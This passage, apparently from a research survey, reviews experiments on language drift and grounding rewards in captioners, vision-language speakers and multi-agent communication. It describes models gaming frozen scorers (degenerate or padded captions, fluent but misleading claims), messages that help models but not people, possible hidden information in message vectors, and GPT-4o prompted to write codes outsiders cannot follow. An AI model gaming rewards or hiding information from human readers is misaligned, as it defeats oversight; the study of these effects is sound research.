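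Gupta and colleagues conclude that their method suffers the least pragmatic drift. They measure drift by the gap between people's accuracy with each speaker and their accuracy with a human speaker, but that gap can also reflect poor captioning. For example, one of their speakers called a bear "a black dog", which they attribute to poor vision. The speaker trained with their method also had a higher BLEU score against human captions, 29.3 compared with 24.2 for a speaker trained only on the captions. People may have understood it better because it wrote better captions rather than because its words had drifted less.

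### Large vision-language models and human listeners

More recent experiments start from large models that already write fluent descriptions. In *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024) placed two agents at different points in a 3D room with three balls. The speaker sees the target ball in blue, but the listener sees all three in red, so the speaker has to describe where the target is.

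The speaker, an open vision-language model called LLaVA-1.5, produced 200 descriptions, and a listener chose a ball for each. In one version the listener was a copy of LLaVA-1.5, and in the other it was people. The speaker was then trained on these choices in four ways, and the resulting models were tested with people on 195 new scenes.

| Training method | Choices by the model | Choices by people |
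|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Contrastive learning | 60.9% | 62.1% |
| Successful descriptions only | 61.5% | 65.6% |
| Every description, paired with the ball chosen | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Preference for the chosen ball over the intended one | 66.7% | 69.2% |

People's choices were better training data in all four cases, but there were three times as many of them, since three people judged each description and the model judged it once. Tang and colleagues also trained for only one round, on descriptions collected beforehand. The speaker could not test new wordings during training and so could not learn to exploit the model listener's errors, which may be why learning from the model did no harm.

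A model can identify the target from another model's descriptions more often than people do, even when the two models were never trained together. This complicates the use of agent accuracy minus human accuracy as a measure of drift. In scenes with randomly placed balls, people found the target from LLaVA's descriptions 55.2% of the time. Groma, a model built to locate objects in images, found it 61.9% of the time without having been trained with LLaVA. When the descriptions were written by people, human accuracy was 90.2% and Groma's was 64.3%. An experiment on drift therefore needs to measure the difference between agent and human accuracy before training as well as after it.

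In the largest of these tests, which involved 586 people, practice with a frozen model listener clearly helped. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained Molmo, another open vision-language model, to describe a marked object so that a listener could point to it in the same picture. One listener was a frozen copy of Molmo, and another was a version trained on eye-tracking data to predict where a person would look after each word. Training used a KL penalty to keep all the speakers close to the original model, which receives the picture.

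| Speaker | People's accuracy | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo before training | 75.2% | 15.4 |
| Rewarded when the frozen copy finds the object | 86.0% | 18.1 |
| Rewarded if the predicted gaze reaches the object at any point | 80.0% | 9.5 |
| Rewarded word by word as the copy's pointing gets closer | 73.9% | 4.4 |
| Rewarded word by word as the predicted gaze gets closer | 75.5% | 4.0 |
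| Human-written descriptions | 92.5% | 3.4 |

Wright and Suhr's gain of almost 11 points contrasts with the 2020 results, in which fine-tuned speakers did worse than the captioner they started from. Wright and Suhr used a much stronger starting model, a listener that could not adapt, and a different task, so their result doesn't show which of these explains the different outcomes. They also had no co-trained listener for comparison.

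Their human tests still suggested that some messages suit a model better than a person. The two speakers with word-by-word rewards did about equally well with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that neither had trained with, but with people, the speaker trained with the copy of Molmo scored 1.6 points lower than the gaze-trained one. Wright and Suhr take this as a sign that people find its behaviour less intelligible. A difference this small is weak evidence, but participants, who heard the messages read aloud, also asked to see the text of this speaker's messages 9% of the time, against 4% for the gaze-trained one. Testing with an unrelated model such as Qwen follows the advice of *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022), a survey that regards automated listeners as only rough indicators of human understanding and recommends human tests whenever possible.

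A frozen listener can share conventions with the speaker from the start. Wright and Suhr note that Molmo understands coordinates, which people cannot use to find an object by eye. A speaker that wrote coordinates would be rewarded when Molmo used them to find the object, but its messages would not help a person. Another of their speakers, rewarded if the copy of Molmo pointed to the object at any stage of the message, told listeners that a bowl stood out because of the red box around it. The researchers had drawn that box only on the speaker's copy of the picture, to mark the target. The sentence was fluent and true of the speaker's picture, and the reward did not discourage it because the rest of the message was enough to find the bowl.

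## When the retrieval model itself becomes the target

Discriminative captioning trains a captioner, the speaker, to describe a picture so that a second model can find it among others. The second model ranks images, and captioning papers usually call it a retriever. The retriever is frozen, but the captioner still gains from any string of words that raises the retriever's score for the picture, whether or not the string helps a person.

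Several experiments below use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches a set of human captions of the same picture. It gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the dataset. Higher is better, and good captioners can score above 100.

### Fluency at higher retrieval weights

Luo, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions*, trained a captioner on the reward

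R = CIDEr(m) − λ L(m, i)

Here L is the VSE++ hinge loss for the message *m* and its image *i* in a batch of 128 images, and λ sets its weight. The CIDEr term is meant to keep the captions fluent. Luo and colleagues also tried combining the loss with ordinary imitation of human captions, but training got stuck with small weights, and the output abruptly became less fluent with larger ones.

The captions were tested on 1,000 pairs of similar pictures, with five people judging each pair. Guessing would give 50% in the two retriever columns and about 19% in the human column.

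| Captions | Retriever used in training | Second retriever | Pairs at least 4 of 5 people got right | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIDEr alone | 68.2% | 65.1% | 56.0% | 126.0 |
| λ = 1 | 72.6% | 70.7% | 61.7% | 127.7 |
| λ = 10 | 79.8% | 79.1% | 64.6% | 114.3 |
| Written by people | 74.3% | 74.1% | 82.4% | – |

A retrieval term with a small weight (λ = 1) improved every measure, including CIDEr. With λ = 10, the captions helped people a little more but were less fluent. For one picture of a plane, the captioner trained on CIDEr alone wrote "a plane is flying in the sky". With λ = 1 it added a sunset, and with λ = 10 it wrote "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset" and so on, without mentioning the plane.

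To check for exploitation, Luo and colleagues separately trained a second retriever with the same architecture and did not use it in the reward. The two retrievers gave similar accuracies, so Luo and colleagues concluded that the captioner had not overfitted to its own retriever. This rules out quirks of one network, but not errors that both share. Both retrievers found the target about five percentage points more often from the λ = 10 captions than from human ones, whereas people did much better with the human captions.

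The retrieval term also improved some kinds of content but not others. On a separate set of pictures, raising λ from 0 to 10 increased the captions' agreement with human captions on colour from 7.2 to 12.9 and on number from 8.9 to 15.7, but agreement on relations between objects fell from 6.2 to 5.4.

*Show, Tell and Discriminate* combined the same two kinds of reward and also found that a moderate weight on retrieval worked best. CIDEr was 112.7 with no retrieval reward, 117.1 at a weight of 1 and 113.7 at a weight of 4. In the runs with a retrieval reward, half the pictures in each batch had no human captions, so retrieval was the only reward for those pictures. The share of captions for which the retriever ranked the right picture first rose from 27.5% to 33.0%. The same retriever had supplied the reward, so the increase could reflect better captions, exploitation of the retriever, or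 both.

The paper also measured the effect of distractors that are too similar to the target. It ranked the uncaptioned pictures by how well they fitted a human caption of the target, then drew distractors from different parts of the ranking. Distractors from the top 100 gave a CIDEr of 114.1, slightly worse than no selection (114.6), while those ranked between 100 and 1,000 gave 117.1. Many of the closest pictures fitted the caption as well as the target did.

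### CLIP similarity as the whole reward

In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, the captioner first learned from human captions and then trained on CLIP similarity alone. Its caption for an airport photograph began with a sensible description of rows of parked planes but ended with "terminal window motion position area motionn".

The table compares this reward with three alternatives. People had listed what was in each picture, and the last three columns give the share of their words that the captions included.

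| Training | Right image ranked first | CIDEr | Background | Objects | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 21.8% | 110.3 | 11.6% | 13.0% | 19.8% |
| CIDEr reward | 20.9% | 124.9 | 13.1% | 23.1% | 22.4% |
| CLIP reward | 42.5% | 11.2 | 20.8% | 26.4% | 24.9% |
| CLIP and grammar reward | 35.8% | 71.0 | 21.8% | 25.5% | 27.5% |

The retriever found the right image from human captions 29.5% of the time, so the broken captions did much better on this measure. CLIP learned to match texts with images, not to judge whether a text is well formed, so it did not stop the captioner from adding loosely related words.

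The grammar reward in the last row was added to fix ungrammatical captions. The researchers took human captions and made damaged copies by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. They then trained a small network on top of CLIP's text encoder, together with the encoder itself, to tell the originals from the damaged copies. The new reward was twice the CLIP similarity plus the estimated probability that the caption was grammatical. With this reward, the airport caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal".

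With this repair, the captions covered about as much of what people had listed as before, but retrieval fell by 6.7 percentage points, a third of the gain over imitation. So some of the original gain probably came from wording that affected CLIP's score without giving a person more information about the picture.

People compared the repaired captions with those of the other captioners on 50 pictures. They preferred the repaired captions to the CIDEr-trained ones by 51% to 31%, with the rest tied. The split against the imitation-trained captioner was 49% to 42%, a gap of less than two standard errors even if all 500 judgements were independent. The comparison did not include the unrepaired captions.

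*Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* retrains its scorer using faulty captions from captioners already trained against CLIP-based rewards, rather than randomly corrupted captions. With one of the image encoders tested, captions averaged 1.5 repeated words before reward training, and CIDEr was 112.4. After training on plain CLIP similarity, captions averaged 11.2 repeated words and CIDEr was 1.1. After training on the retrained scorer instead, they averaged 2.6 repeated words and CIDEr was 81.4.

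Both repairs deal with faults that researchers had already found. Examples from a captioner that has learned to exploit the scorer's weaknesses are probably more useful than randomly shuffled words, because they show which faults the reward encourages. But the new scorer is frozen too, and the next captioner can learn to exploit faults that the examples did not include. Developers could repeat the cycle, collecting new failures each time, though this method runs it only once.

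### DiscriTune and the move away from web captions

Dessì and colleagues used a method they called DiscriTune to train a captioner against frozen CLIP and 99 random distractors. They used no human captions and no grammar term in the reward, yet they noticed no repetition or broken grammar. They attribute this to starting from a captioner that was already fluent.

That cannot be the full explanation, because the captioner that produced "motionn" had also learned from human captions first. Another possible reason is that DiscriTune changes the captioner very little at each step. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 10⁻⁷, and training on COCO lasted about 24,000 updates. Small steps can keep a speaker near its starting point, much as a KL penalty does, but only if training is short. Dessì and colleagues found informally that the learning rate had little effect on the results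 as long as it was not large. They did not test whether the captions would stay fluent over a much longer run.

Their main captioner was ClipCap, which passes features from CLIP's image encoder to the language model GPT-2. One version was trained on COCO, a dataset of photographs with descriptive captions written by people. The other was trained on Conceptual Captions, which pairs web images with their alt text, the text a web page attaches to an image. Each version was then fine-tuned with DiscriTune on images from its own dataset. The retrieval columns show how often CLIP picked the right image from a set of 100.

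| Captioner's dataset | Test dataset | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | Retrieval before | Retrieval after | Retrieval, human captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | COCO | 108.55 | 105.40 | 74.2% | 84.8% | 76.3% |
| COCO | Flickr | 41.65 | 44.78 | 65.9% | 79.4% | 88.7% |
| Conceptual Captions | Conceptual Captions | 87.22 | 55.26 | 82.5% | 94.4% | 81.6% |
| Conceptual Captions | COCO | 37.03 | 53.20 | 73.4% | 81.6% | 76.3% |
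| Conceptual Captions | Flickr | 27.57 | 36.35 | 76.7% | 87.8% | 88.7% |

CIDEr fell by 32 points on Conceptual Captions, but this may overstate the drift because many of the reference captions are poor descriptions. One is "digital art selected for the #", which ClipCap had learned to reproduce exactly. After DiscriTune training, the caption for the same image was "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". The adjectives most typical of DiscriTune's captions were words like "red", "green" and "blue", while those most typical of the human captions included "new", "other" and "musical".

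The same captioner moved closer to human captions on COCO and Flickr, although it never trained on either dataset. So it had drifted from the style of alt text towards the way people ordinarily describe pictures. Lower overlap with the original training text indicates damage only if that text used words the way developers want to preserve.

DiscriTune also improved BLIP, a captioner that doesn't use CLIP's image encoder. On Flickr, its retrieval accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.8% and its CIDEr from 70.6 to 74.8. The gains therefore do not depend on the captioner and retriever sharing an encoder.

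Dessì and colleagues then asked people to pick the target from ten similar Conceptual Captions images, using 500 such sets. People chose correctly 36.2% of the time with the original ClipCap captions, 42.8% with the human captions and 47.6% with DiscriTune's. The improvement over ClipCap is clear. The advantage over the human captions is only about one and a half standard errors if the answers are independent, and those captions were alt text not written for this task. On COCO, where the human captions are better, CLIP's accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher with DiscriTune's captions than with human ones, but Dessì and colleagues did not test people on that dataset.

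In the human test, one participant found the right image from a partly false caption. DiscriTune had wrongly described a cartoon avatar as a bird, but had also mentioned its pink nose. A retrieval reward would barely penalise this mistake either.

### Captions that help CLIP but not people

Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues had found almost the opposite a year earlier in *Communication breakdown* (2022). They used the COCO version of ClipCap without retrieval training. Each target was a frame from a video, and the nine distractors were other frames from the same scene. People who could see all ten frames had written the human captions, which averaged 23 tokens. ClipCap received only the target and wrote about 11 tokens.

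CLIP found the right frame 27.9% of the time with ClipCap's captions and 17.4% with the human ones, compared with 10% by chance. The researchers then gave people both kinds of caption for 1,044 of the sets.

| Who chose the frame | Human captions | ClipCap captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| CLIP | 16.3% | 50.0% |

CLIP scored 50% because the researchers chose equal numbers of sets that it had got right and wrong with ClipCap's captions. The 27.9% from the full test is a fairer measure of how much these captions help CLIP. Even so, people scored only slightly above chance with captions that gave CLIP nearly three times chance accuracy.

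The captions do not look informative. One was "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it". They might have helped CLIP only to rule out frames from much earlier or later in the scene, so the researchers repeated the test with only the target and its two closest frames as candidates. CLIP still chose correctly 48.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. ClipCap also tended to change its wording when the target moved to a nearby frame, even when the two frames would look almost identical to a person. Some of these small changes must carry information about the frame, but Dessì and colleagues could not establish how CLIP used it.

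Both ClipCap and the retriever rely on CLIP image encoders, which may explain part of the effect. If two frames differ slightly in CLIP's features, ClipCap can choose different words for them, and CLIP can then match those words to the right frame. The later DiscriTune experiments provide a rough check on a larger version of the same test, where CLIP found the target from 28.7% of ClipCap's captions, 24.0% of BLIP's and 22.3% of human ones. BLIP's advantage over the human captions was much smaller than ClipCap's, as this explanation would predict, although the two captioners also differ in other ways.

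As with Groma and LLaVA in the 3D-room experiment, nobody had trained ClipCap and the retriever together, so this mismatch does not come from one model learning to exploit the other. A retrieval reward can therefore strengthen signals already in the captions that help a model but not a person.

### Why one test favours people and the other doesn't

The difficulty of the distractors probably explains much of the difference. People scored 36.2% with untrained ClipCap captions in the Conceptual Captions test and 12.8% in the video test, though the two tests used different versions of ClipCap. The Conceptual Captions test used similar images as distractors but excluded near-duplicates, so a caption about a woman and children in the water can distinguish one beach picture from another. The same caption doesn't help someone choose among ten video frames of the same woman and children.

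The human captions also differed between the two tests. In the video test, people wrote captions to pick out one frame, using details such as a barely visible backpack. These captions work well for people, but CLIP had little training on such text. The alt text in the other test had little visual detail, so a plain description could compete with it.

DiscriTune training was the remaining difference, and it raised people's accuracy in the easier test by 11.4 percentage points. With video frames, CLIP's accuracy with the Conceptual Captions version of ClipCap rose from 26.8% to 36.2% after training, but Dessì and colleagues did not test people on the new captions, so whether the training would help them there is unknown. If people's accuracy stayed near 13%, the training would mostly have strengthened signals that only CLIP could use, whereas if they improved as much as CLIP did, it would have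 added visible details.

A retrieval reward is thus more likely to produce captions people can use when the distractors differ from the target in ways people would put into words. When the distractors are nearly identical to the target, ordinary words help little, so the reward depends mostly on whatever else affects the scorer. The ranking experiment in *Show, Tell and Discriminate* also favoured moderately difficult distractors, though for a different reason.

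Dessì and colleagues suggest alternating between several retrievers so that the captioner is less likely to overfit one of them. Averaging listeners trained on different data helped in the game with coloured shapes. But the retrievers would need to differ in more than their random starting weights, because Luo and colleagues' two retrievers agreed closely and still rated the same captions higher than people did.

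### A reader that never receives the picture

A different kind of reward removes the image from the scorer altogether. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, reward a caption for allowing a text-only language model to answer multiple-choice questions about the picture. If the model answers *N* questions using only the caption, the reward is

R = (number of correct answers) / N

A large vision-language model writes questions about each image, and a smaller one tries to answer each question with and without the image. Xing and colleagues keep a question only if the smaller model is right with the image and wrong without it. This is meant to remove questions that a model could answer from general knowledge or the question's wording alone. About 75,000 images remain after filtering.

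During training, the captioner writes several captions for an image without seeing the questions. The text-only reader answers the questions from each caption. Training, which includes a KL penalty, then makes captions that scored above their group's average more probable. The answer options appear in a random order each time, so the captioner cannot gain by steering the reader towards a particular letter.

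Suppose the caption for the child on the rock is "A punk sits on a rock", and one question is "Who is sitting there?", with the options a child, a teenager, an old man and nobody. The reader would probably choose the teenager, and the caption would lose reward. Like distractors in a retrieval reward, the questions protect a word's meaning when the right answer depends on it. A caption can no longer gain reward just through slight changes in wording that match CLIP's image features, because the reader has no image features to match them with. A grammar score does not remove that weakness.

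Xing and colleagues compared their reward with two others in which a vision-language model rated the caption directly. One, UnifiedReward, had learned from short captions and gave shorter text higher ratings. The captioner's output shrank during training until it was only ":description". The other, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave long text higher ratings, and the captioner learned to add passages unrelated to the image.

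The table shows how well a text-only model answered questions using each captioner's output, averaged over the same set of benchmarks. All four captioners start from the same model of about 3 billion parameters.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.9% |
| Rating by UnifiedReward | 38.4% |
| Rating by Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.5% |
| Questions answered from the caption | 48.3% |

A captioner from the same family with 72 billion parameters also scored 48.3%. This test favours CapRL somewhat because it closely resembles the training reward and its reader is a fine-tuned version of the one used in training. A more independent test used the captions to train new vision-language models. Models trained on the CapRL captioner's captions averaged 58.7% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 56.7% for models trained on existing captions of the same images. On another set of images, the averages were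 59.9% and 57.1%. These results show that the captions carry useful information for models, but Xing and colleagues did not test whether they are also more useful to people.

The reader is still a frozen model, and some unnatural strings may push it towards the right answer. But such a string would have to work on questions the captioner was not given and with the answers in any order, which is considerably harder than finding words that raise a single similarity score.

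### Details that no question checks

The new weakness is that the questions don't cover everything in a caption. In a smaller experiment with 20,000 images, average accuracy was 48.0% after training with one question per image and 48.5% with three. The method therefore needs few questions, but most statements in a long caption can go unchecked. If a caption correctly says that a child is sitting on the rock but adds an imaginary red hat, it is penalized only if a question involves the hat.

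*CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under a reward based on answering questions, the share of caption content that was true of the image fell markedly late in training while the reward kept rising. Tang and colleagues explain that the captioner earns more reward by mentioning more, since any extra detail might answer a question, and is not penalized for false details that no question covers.

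Their remedy separates two qualities. Completeness is the share of facts in the image that the caption includes. Correctness is the share of facts in the caption that are true of the image. Neither can be counted exactly, so the method estimates completeness with questions, as CapRL does. For correctness, it splits the caption into separate claims, and a frozen vision-language model rates how well the image supports each claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is

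R = α R_completeness + (1 − α) R_correctness

where α sets the balance between the two.

The correctness term would lower the reward for "punk" even if no question was about the child and no distractor contained a child. It is closer to a grounding loss for each claim than for the whole message, so one wrong word lowers the reward even when the other words are right and identify the picture. But it also puts a model that receives the image back into the reward. If that model wrongly accepts a claim, the captioner can learn to make such claims more often.

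A captioner could also raise its correctness score by padding, because the score is an average over claims. A caption with five claims, one of them false, scores 0.8 if the judge rates them all accurately. Adding five safe statements, such as that the picture shows an outdoor scene, raises the score to 0.9 and halves the penalty for the false claim. Completeness does not fall when a caption gets longer, and the formula has no separate penalty for length.

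Tang and colleagues also try to widen the range of questions by using four vision-language models to write them, which makes the reward less dependent on the details any one model tends to cover. The final dataset has about ten questions for each of 44,000 images. Their test for variety is less convincing because it measures the variance of the similarities between questions. Ten unrelated questions that were all equally dissimilar would score zero, the same as ten copies of one question.

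A model judged each captioner's captions against those of three established systems, with a score of zero meaning an even record. Training raised the captioner's average from 41.4 to 46.4. CapRL's captioner scored 17.6, but it had started from an older model that scored −6.9, so the comparison does not show which reward works better. The judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, was also one of the four models that wrote the training questions. Some of the five-point gain may therefore come from captions that cover details this model tends to reward.

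## Grounding losses for agents that see and act

A captioner only has to describe a picture, but an agent that moves around a shared world also has to act on the descriptions it receives. A word's meaning can therefore change both in how the speaker uses it and in how the listener acts on it. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) present LAMARL, a method that trains both speaker and listener on descriptions of the world while the agents learn their task.

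In the main example, four agents hunt two prey on a grid. Each agent knows its own position but sees only the five-by-five block of squares around it. Before every move, it broadcasts a short message about any prey in view, such as "Prey South East". The agents start with no language and learn the words and the task at the same time.

### Reward for actions, descriptions for words

Each agent minimises the sum of four losses:

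L = β_π L_π + β_V L_V + β_capt L_capt + β_CLIP L_CLIP

The first two losses come from a standard reinforcement learning method. L_π is a policy-gradient loss on the agent's actions, and L_V trains the agent's estimate of future reward. The other two losses concern language.

L_capt is a captioning loss on the agent's own observation *o*. If the correct description consists of the words t₁ to t_K, then

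L_capt = − Σ_k log p(t_k | o, earlier words)

L_CLIP trains the part of the agent that reads incoming messages. One encoder turns the team's observations into a vector, and another does the same for the team's descriptions. The loss is the sum of the cosines for mismatched pairs minus the sum for matched pairs, which makes it simpler than the related softmax loss that image rankers use. When the vocabulary is tiny, many of the 1,024 examples in a batch are bound to share a description, and the loss treats one example's observations and another's identical description as a mismatch even though the words fit.

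The descriptions come from an "oracle", a set of hand-written rules that converts any observation into words. For the hunting game, it uses only the words "Prey", "North", "South", "East", "West" and "Center". The largest vocabulary in the experiments has 11 words.

Toquebiau and colleagues set each β to 1 divided by that loss's value at the previous training step. If the captioning loss falls from 2 to 0.1, its weight rises from 0.5 to 10, so the pressure to describe things correctly doesn't fade as the agent improves. (The policy and contrastive terms can be zero or negative, where the printed rule would give an enormous or reversed weight, so the code presumably treats those cases differently.)

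In this objective, the task reward scores actions, while the part of the agent that writes messages learns from the captioning loss, so a team gains little by using a different word for north. The listener's later layers learn from reward and could in principle link "North" to any action, but as in the two-word game, a speaker kept close to English leads the listener to use the English meaning too.

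The method thus removes most of the pressure that made the speakers drift in the translation and picture-guessing games, so the experiments don't show how well a grounding loss prevents drift under that pressure.

### Tasks, baselines and ablations

Toquebiau and colleagues tested five tasks, training seven teams per method on each.

| Task | Agents | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey, on a grid | 4 | Catch two prey |
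| Foraging, on a grid | 4 | Collect gems, some of which need two or three agents |
| Coordinated Placement, on a grid | 2 | Stand on landmarks of the same colour |
| Colour Reference, continuous space | 2 | Reach a landmark that only the partner can identify |
| Predator-Prey, continuous space | 2 | Catch one prey |

LAMARL had the best final performance on all five and learned fastest on three. It beat agents that did not communicate, agents that invented their own code, agents whose invented code had to preserve information about the observation, and a version of LangGround, an earlier method. Its messages averaged 1.19 words.

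The comparison is probably unfair to LangGround, the older method, because Toquebiau and colleagues limited its messages to four numbers, whereas the original used 256. The same limit affects their comparison of how neatly the agents' representations of what they see, which underlie the messages, group by description. LAMARL scored 0.59 and LangGround 0.06 on a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1. But LAMARL's representations had 16 numbers, and it had trained that layer to produce the same descriptions used for the grouping.

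The ablations, run on the hunting game, are more informative:

- Agents that sent the oracle's perfect messages did no better than agents that wrote their own, so the learned descriptions were good enough for the task.
- Agents that learned to describe their observations but could not send messages did better than silent agents without language training.
- Among agents that sent the oracle's messages, those with language training also did better.
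- Agents that broadcast their raw observations did worse than those that communicated in words, although the raw observations contain more information.

So learning to describe helps an agent even when no other agent receives its descriptions. Toquebiau and colleagues attribute this to language giving the agents better internal representations. But the oracle mentions only what matters for the task, which tells the agents what to look for. Training them to predict the prey's coordinates as numbers might have helped as much, but the experiments did not include this control.

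To test whether the words mean the same thing outside the original team, the researchers also assembled teams from agents trained in up to four separate runs. LAMARL's success rate fell moderately but remained the highest, while the success rates of agents with invented codes fell more. Like Gupta and colleagues' test with mixed partners, this is evidence against private conventions, though some of the drop in success may come from clashing strategies.

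In the second test, the researchers placed agents in an empty arena and sent them messages about prey that did not exist. When told that prey was to the north, the agents moved north more often than they did without a message. The effect was less clear for "West", because these agents already tended to go left. The test directly checks what a word means to the listener by whether the listener's action fits the message. It covered only four directions and one team's agents, and nobody repeated it at intervals during training to see whether the responses changed.

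### LangGround and messages that remain vectors

Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, leave more room for drift. In their method, LangGround, a message is a list of 256 numbers, and the task reward helps to shape it. A second loss pulls it towards the vector of an English sentence:

L = L_RL + λ Σ [1 − cos(c, d)]

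Here *c* is the agent's message and *d* is the vector of a reference sentence for the same observation and action. A person reads a message by looking up the reference sentence whose vector is closest to it.

The reference sentences came from GPT-4 agents that played the same games through a text interface. The two methods therefore need different kinds of supervision:

| | LAMARL | LangGround |
|---|---|---|
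| Messages | Words from a vocabulary of 6 to 11 | 256 numbers |
| Source of descriptions | Hand-written rules | GPT-4 agents playing the game |
| Coverage | Every observation | 1,893 to 2,550 examples per game |
| What they describe | What the agent sees | What it sees, does and plans |
| Can task reward change the message? | Not directly | Yes |

With LangGround, developers don't have to write a rule for every description, but they still have to write rules that turn each game into text for GPT-4. Neither method used sentences that people wrote.

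Li and colleagues tested LangGround on two games. In a predator game with stationary prey, it matched the best earlier methods. In a search-and-rescue game, where three agents defuse bombs that need different tools, it needed fewer steps than any of them. The language loss sped up learning, but too high a λ hurt task performance and too low a λ left the messages far from English. Some of the benefit probably comes from imitation, because a reference sentence like "moving down from (0, 3)" includes what a competent player did as well as what it saw.

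The agents' messages matched the reference sentences much less closely when the reference data covered fewer situations. On a 10-by-10 grid, the average cosine between the two was 0.78 with full coverage. In uncovered situations, it was 0.67 when 75% of situations were covered and 0.30 when 50% were. With half the situations missing, the agents did not reliably carry over the words for covered situations to new ones.

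A high cosine doesn't guarantee the right meaning either. Li and colleagues held out four prey positions from training on a smaller grid, then checked the messages about them. Their example message for prey at (1, 1) translates as a sentence about prey at (1, 0). Messages for that position had an average cosine of 0.81, the same as for prey at (1, 3), where the example names the right square. Sentence vectors evidently give little weight to a single digit, even though a teammate needs it.

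The lookup can also hide drift, because it returns a fluent sentence whatever the agent sends. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its reference sentence also has a perpendicular component with 0.6 of the vector's length. Trained partners could use that component for information that never appears in the translation. Li and colleagues did not test for this. In *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead compress messages into discrete symbols, which leave less room for hidden information, and use text from a language model to align the symbols with human concepts.

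Li and colleagues also paired two trained agents with a GPT-4 agent that neither had encountered before. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, so lower is better.

| Trained agents | Predator game, sees nearby squares | Predator game, sees own square only | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGround | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Invented code that preserves the observation | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
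| No communication | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

The invented code carries information about what the agents see, but GPT-4 cannot read it. In the predator game, LangGround leads the agents that use this code by at most about one and a half standard errors, and in search and rescue those agents do better than LangGround. LangGround's lead over silent agents is much clearer in two of the three games. These results are weak evidence that alignment with English, and not just good coordination, helped an unfamiliar teammate.

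### When two agents see differently

All the agents in a LAMARL or LangGround team have the same kind of view. Ochiai and colleagues instead gave their two agents different frozen image encoders to see how much meaning they could still share. The agents invented captions of five tokens each, from a vocabulary of 100.

Both agents receive the same photograph, cropped and flipped differently. As a formula, the listener's rule for choosing between the speaker's caption, c*, and its own, *c*, is to accept c* with probability

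r = min(1, p(h | c*) / p(h | c))

where *h* stands for the listener's visual features. Only the listener's own view enters the formula, so a proposal that fits the speaker's view but not the listener's will usually fail.

The listener then trains on the winning caption using three losses. A contrastive loss pulls the caption's vector towards the photograph's and away from those of other photographs. A matching loss trains the listener to tell correct pairs of captions and photographs from incorrect ones. A language-modelling loss trains it to produce the winning caption. Together, these losses keep an agent consistent with the captions it has adopted, even if those captions are poor.

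These losses have limits. When listeners accepted every proposal, the agents still agreed closely, but their vocabulary collapsed to an average of 3.5 different captions, compared with 91 under the normal rule. Agents then identified the right photograph among ten from a partner's caption only 15.8% of the time, compared with 62.0% under the normal rule. High agreement between agents is therefore a poor sign of grounding, since two agents can agree perfectly by giving everything the same name.

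The next table compares three pairs of encoders. DINOv2 and MAE are image models trained in different ways. The second column shows the correlation between the two encoders' similarity scores for pairs of photographs, and the third shows the same measure for the agents' captions.

| Encoders | Similarity of vision | Similarity of captions | Right photograph out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical DINOv2 models | 1.00 | 0.94 | 75.5% |
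| Large and small DINOv2 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 62.0% |
| DINOv2 and MAE | 0.07 | 0.67 | 35.5% |

With a large and a small DINOv2, the agents shared 39% fewer captions than the identical pair, but each caption covered a similarly narrow range of photographs. With DINOv2 and MAE, they shared far fewer captions, which grouped quite different objects together. These captions also suited the DINOv2 agent better. It picked its partner's caption for a photograph from ten candidates 70.3% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the MAE agent.

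Ochiai and colleagues ran each pair only three times, so the smaller differences are uncertain. But the main pattern plausibly means that, among agents that speak English, a listener can't detect when a speaker starts to misuse a word that depends on a distinction the listener's encoder barely registers. The same would apply to a frozen image ranker whose vision differs greatly from the agents'.

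### Pretrained models that receive new instructions

Large vision-language models have already learned which English words fit which pictures. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, asked whether such models would still adopt other wording for a task. They tested four models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, in games with ten candidate images. They changed only the prompts and did not train the models.

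The models did adopt new wording. When asked for a concise language, pairs of GPT-4o agents that shared its vocabulary identified flags and photographs more accurately than they did with ordinary English of similar length. The models also partly succeeded when asked for messages that outsiders would struggle to follow.

Carmeli and colleagues then showed GPT-4o's messages about flags to 15 people who did not know the new vocabulary. The participants chose correctly 85% of the time with ordinary descriptions and 43% with concise ones. Length explains some of that drop, since the ordinary messages had five words and the concise ones had one. The participants did worst with the messages meant to exclude outsiders. A second copy of GPT-4o, also without the vocabulary, scored 97% with ordinary messages and 71% with concise ones, so its lead over people grew from 12 points to 28. CLIP had a similar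 advantage over people with ClipCap's captions.

This shows that knowing the ordinary meaning of words does not stop a model from using others on request. It doesn't show drift, because the models' parameters stayed the same and a new prompt would bring back ordinary English. A grounding loss acts only during training, so it played no part in these games. The results also don't show whether rewarding success would lead a model to such wording without being asked. The models came closest to unprompted change when the researchers limited ordinary descriptions to a single word. Three of the four then coined some new words, but they almost stopped when allowed two words.

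### What training on success and brevity did

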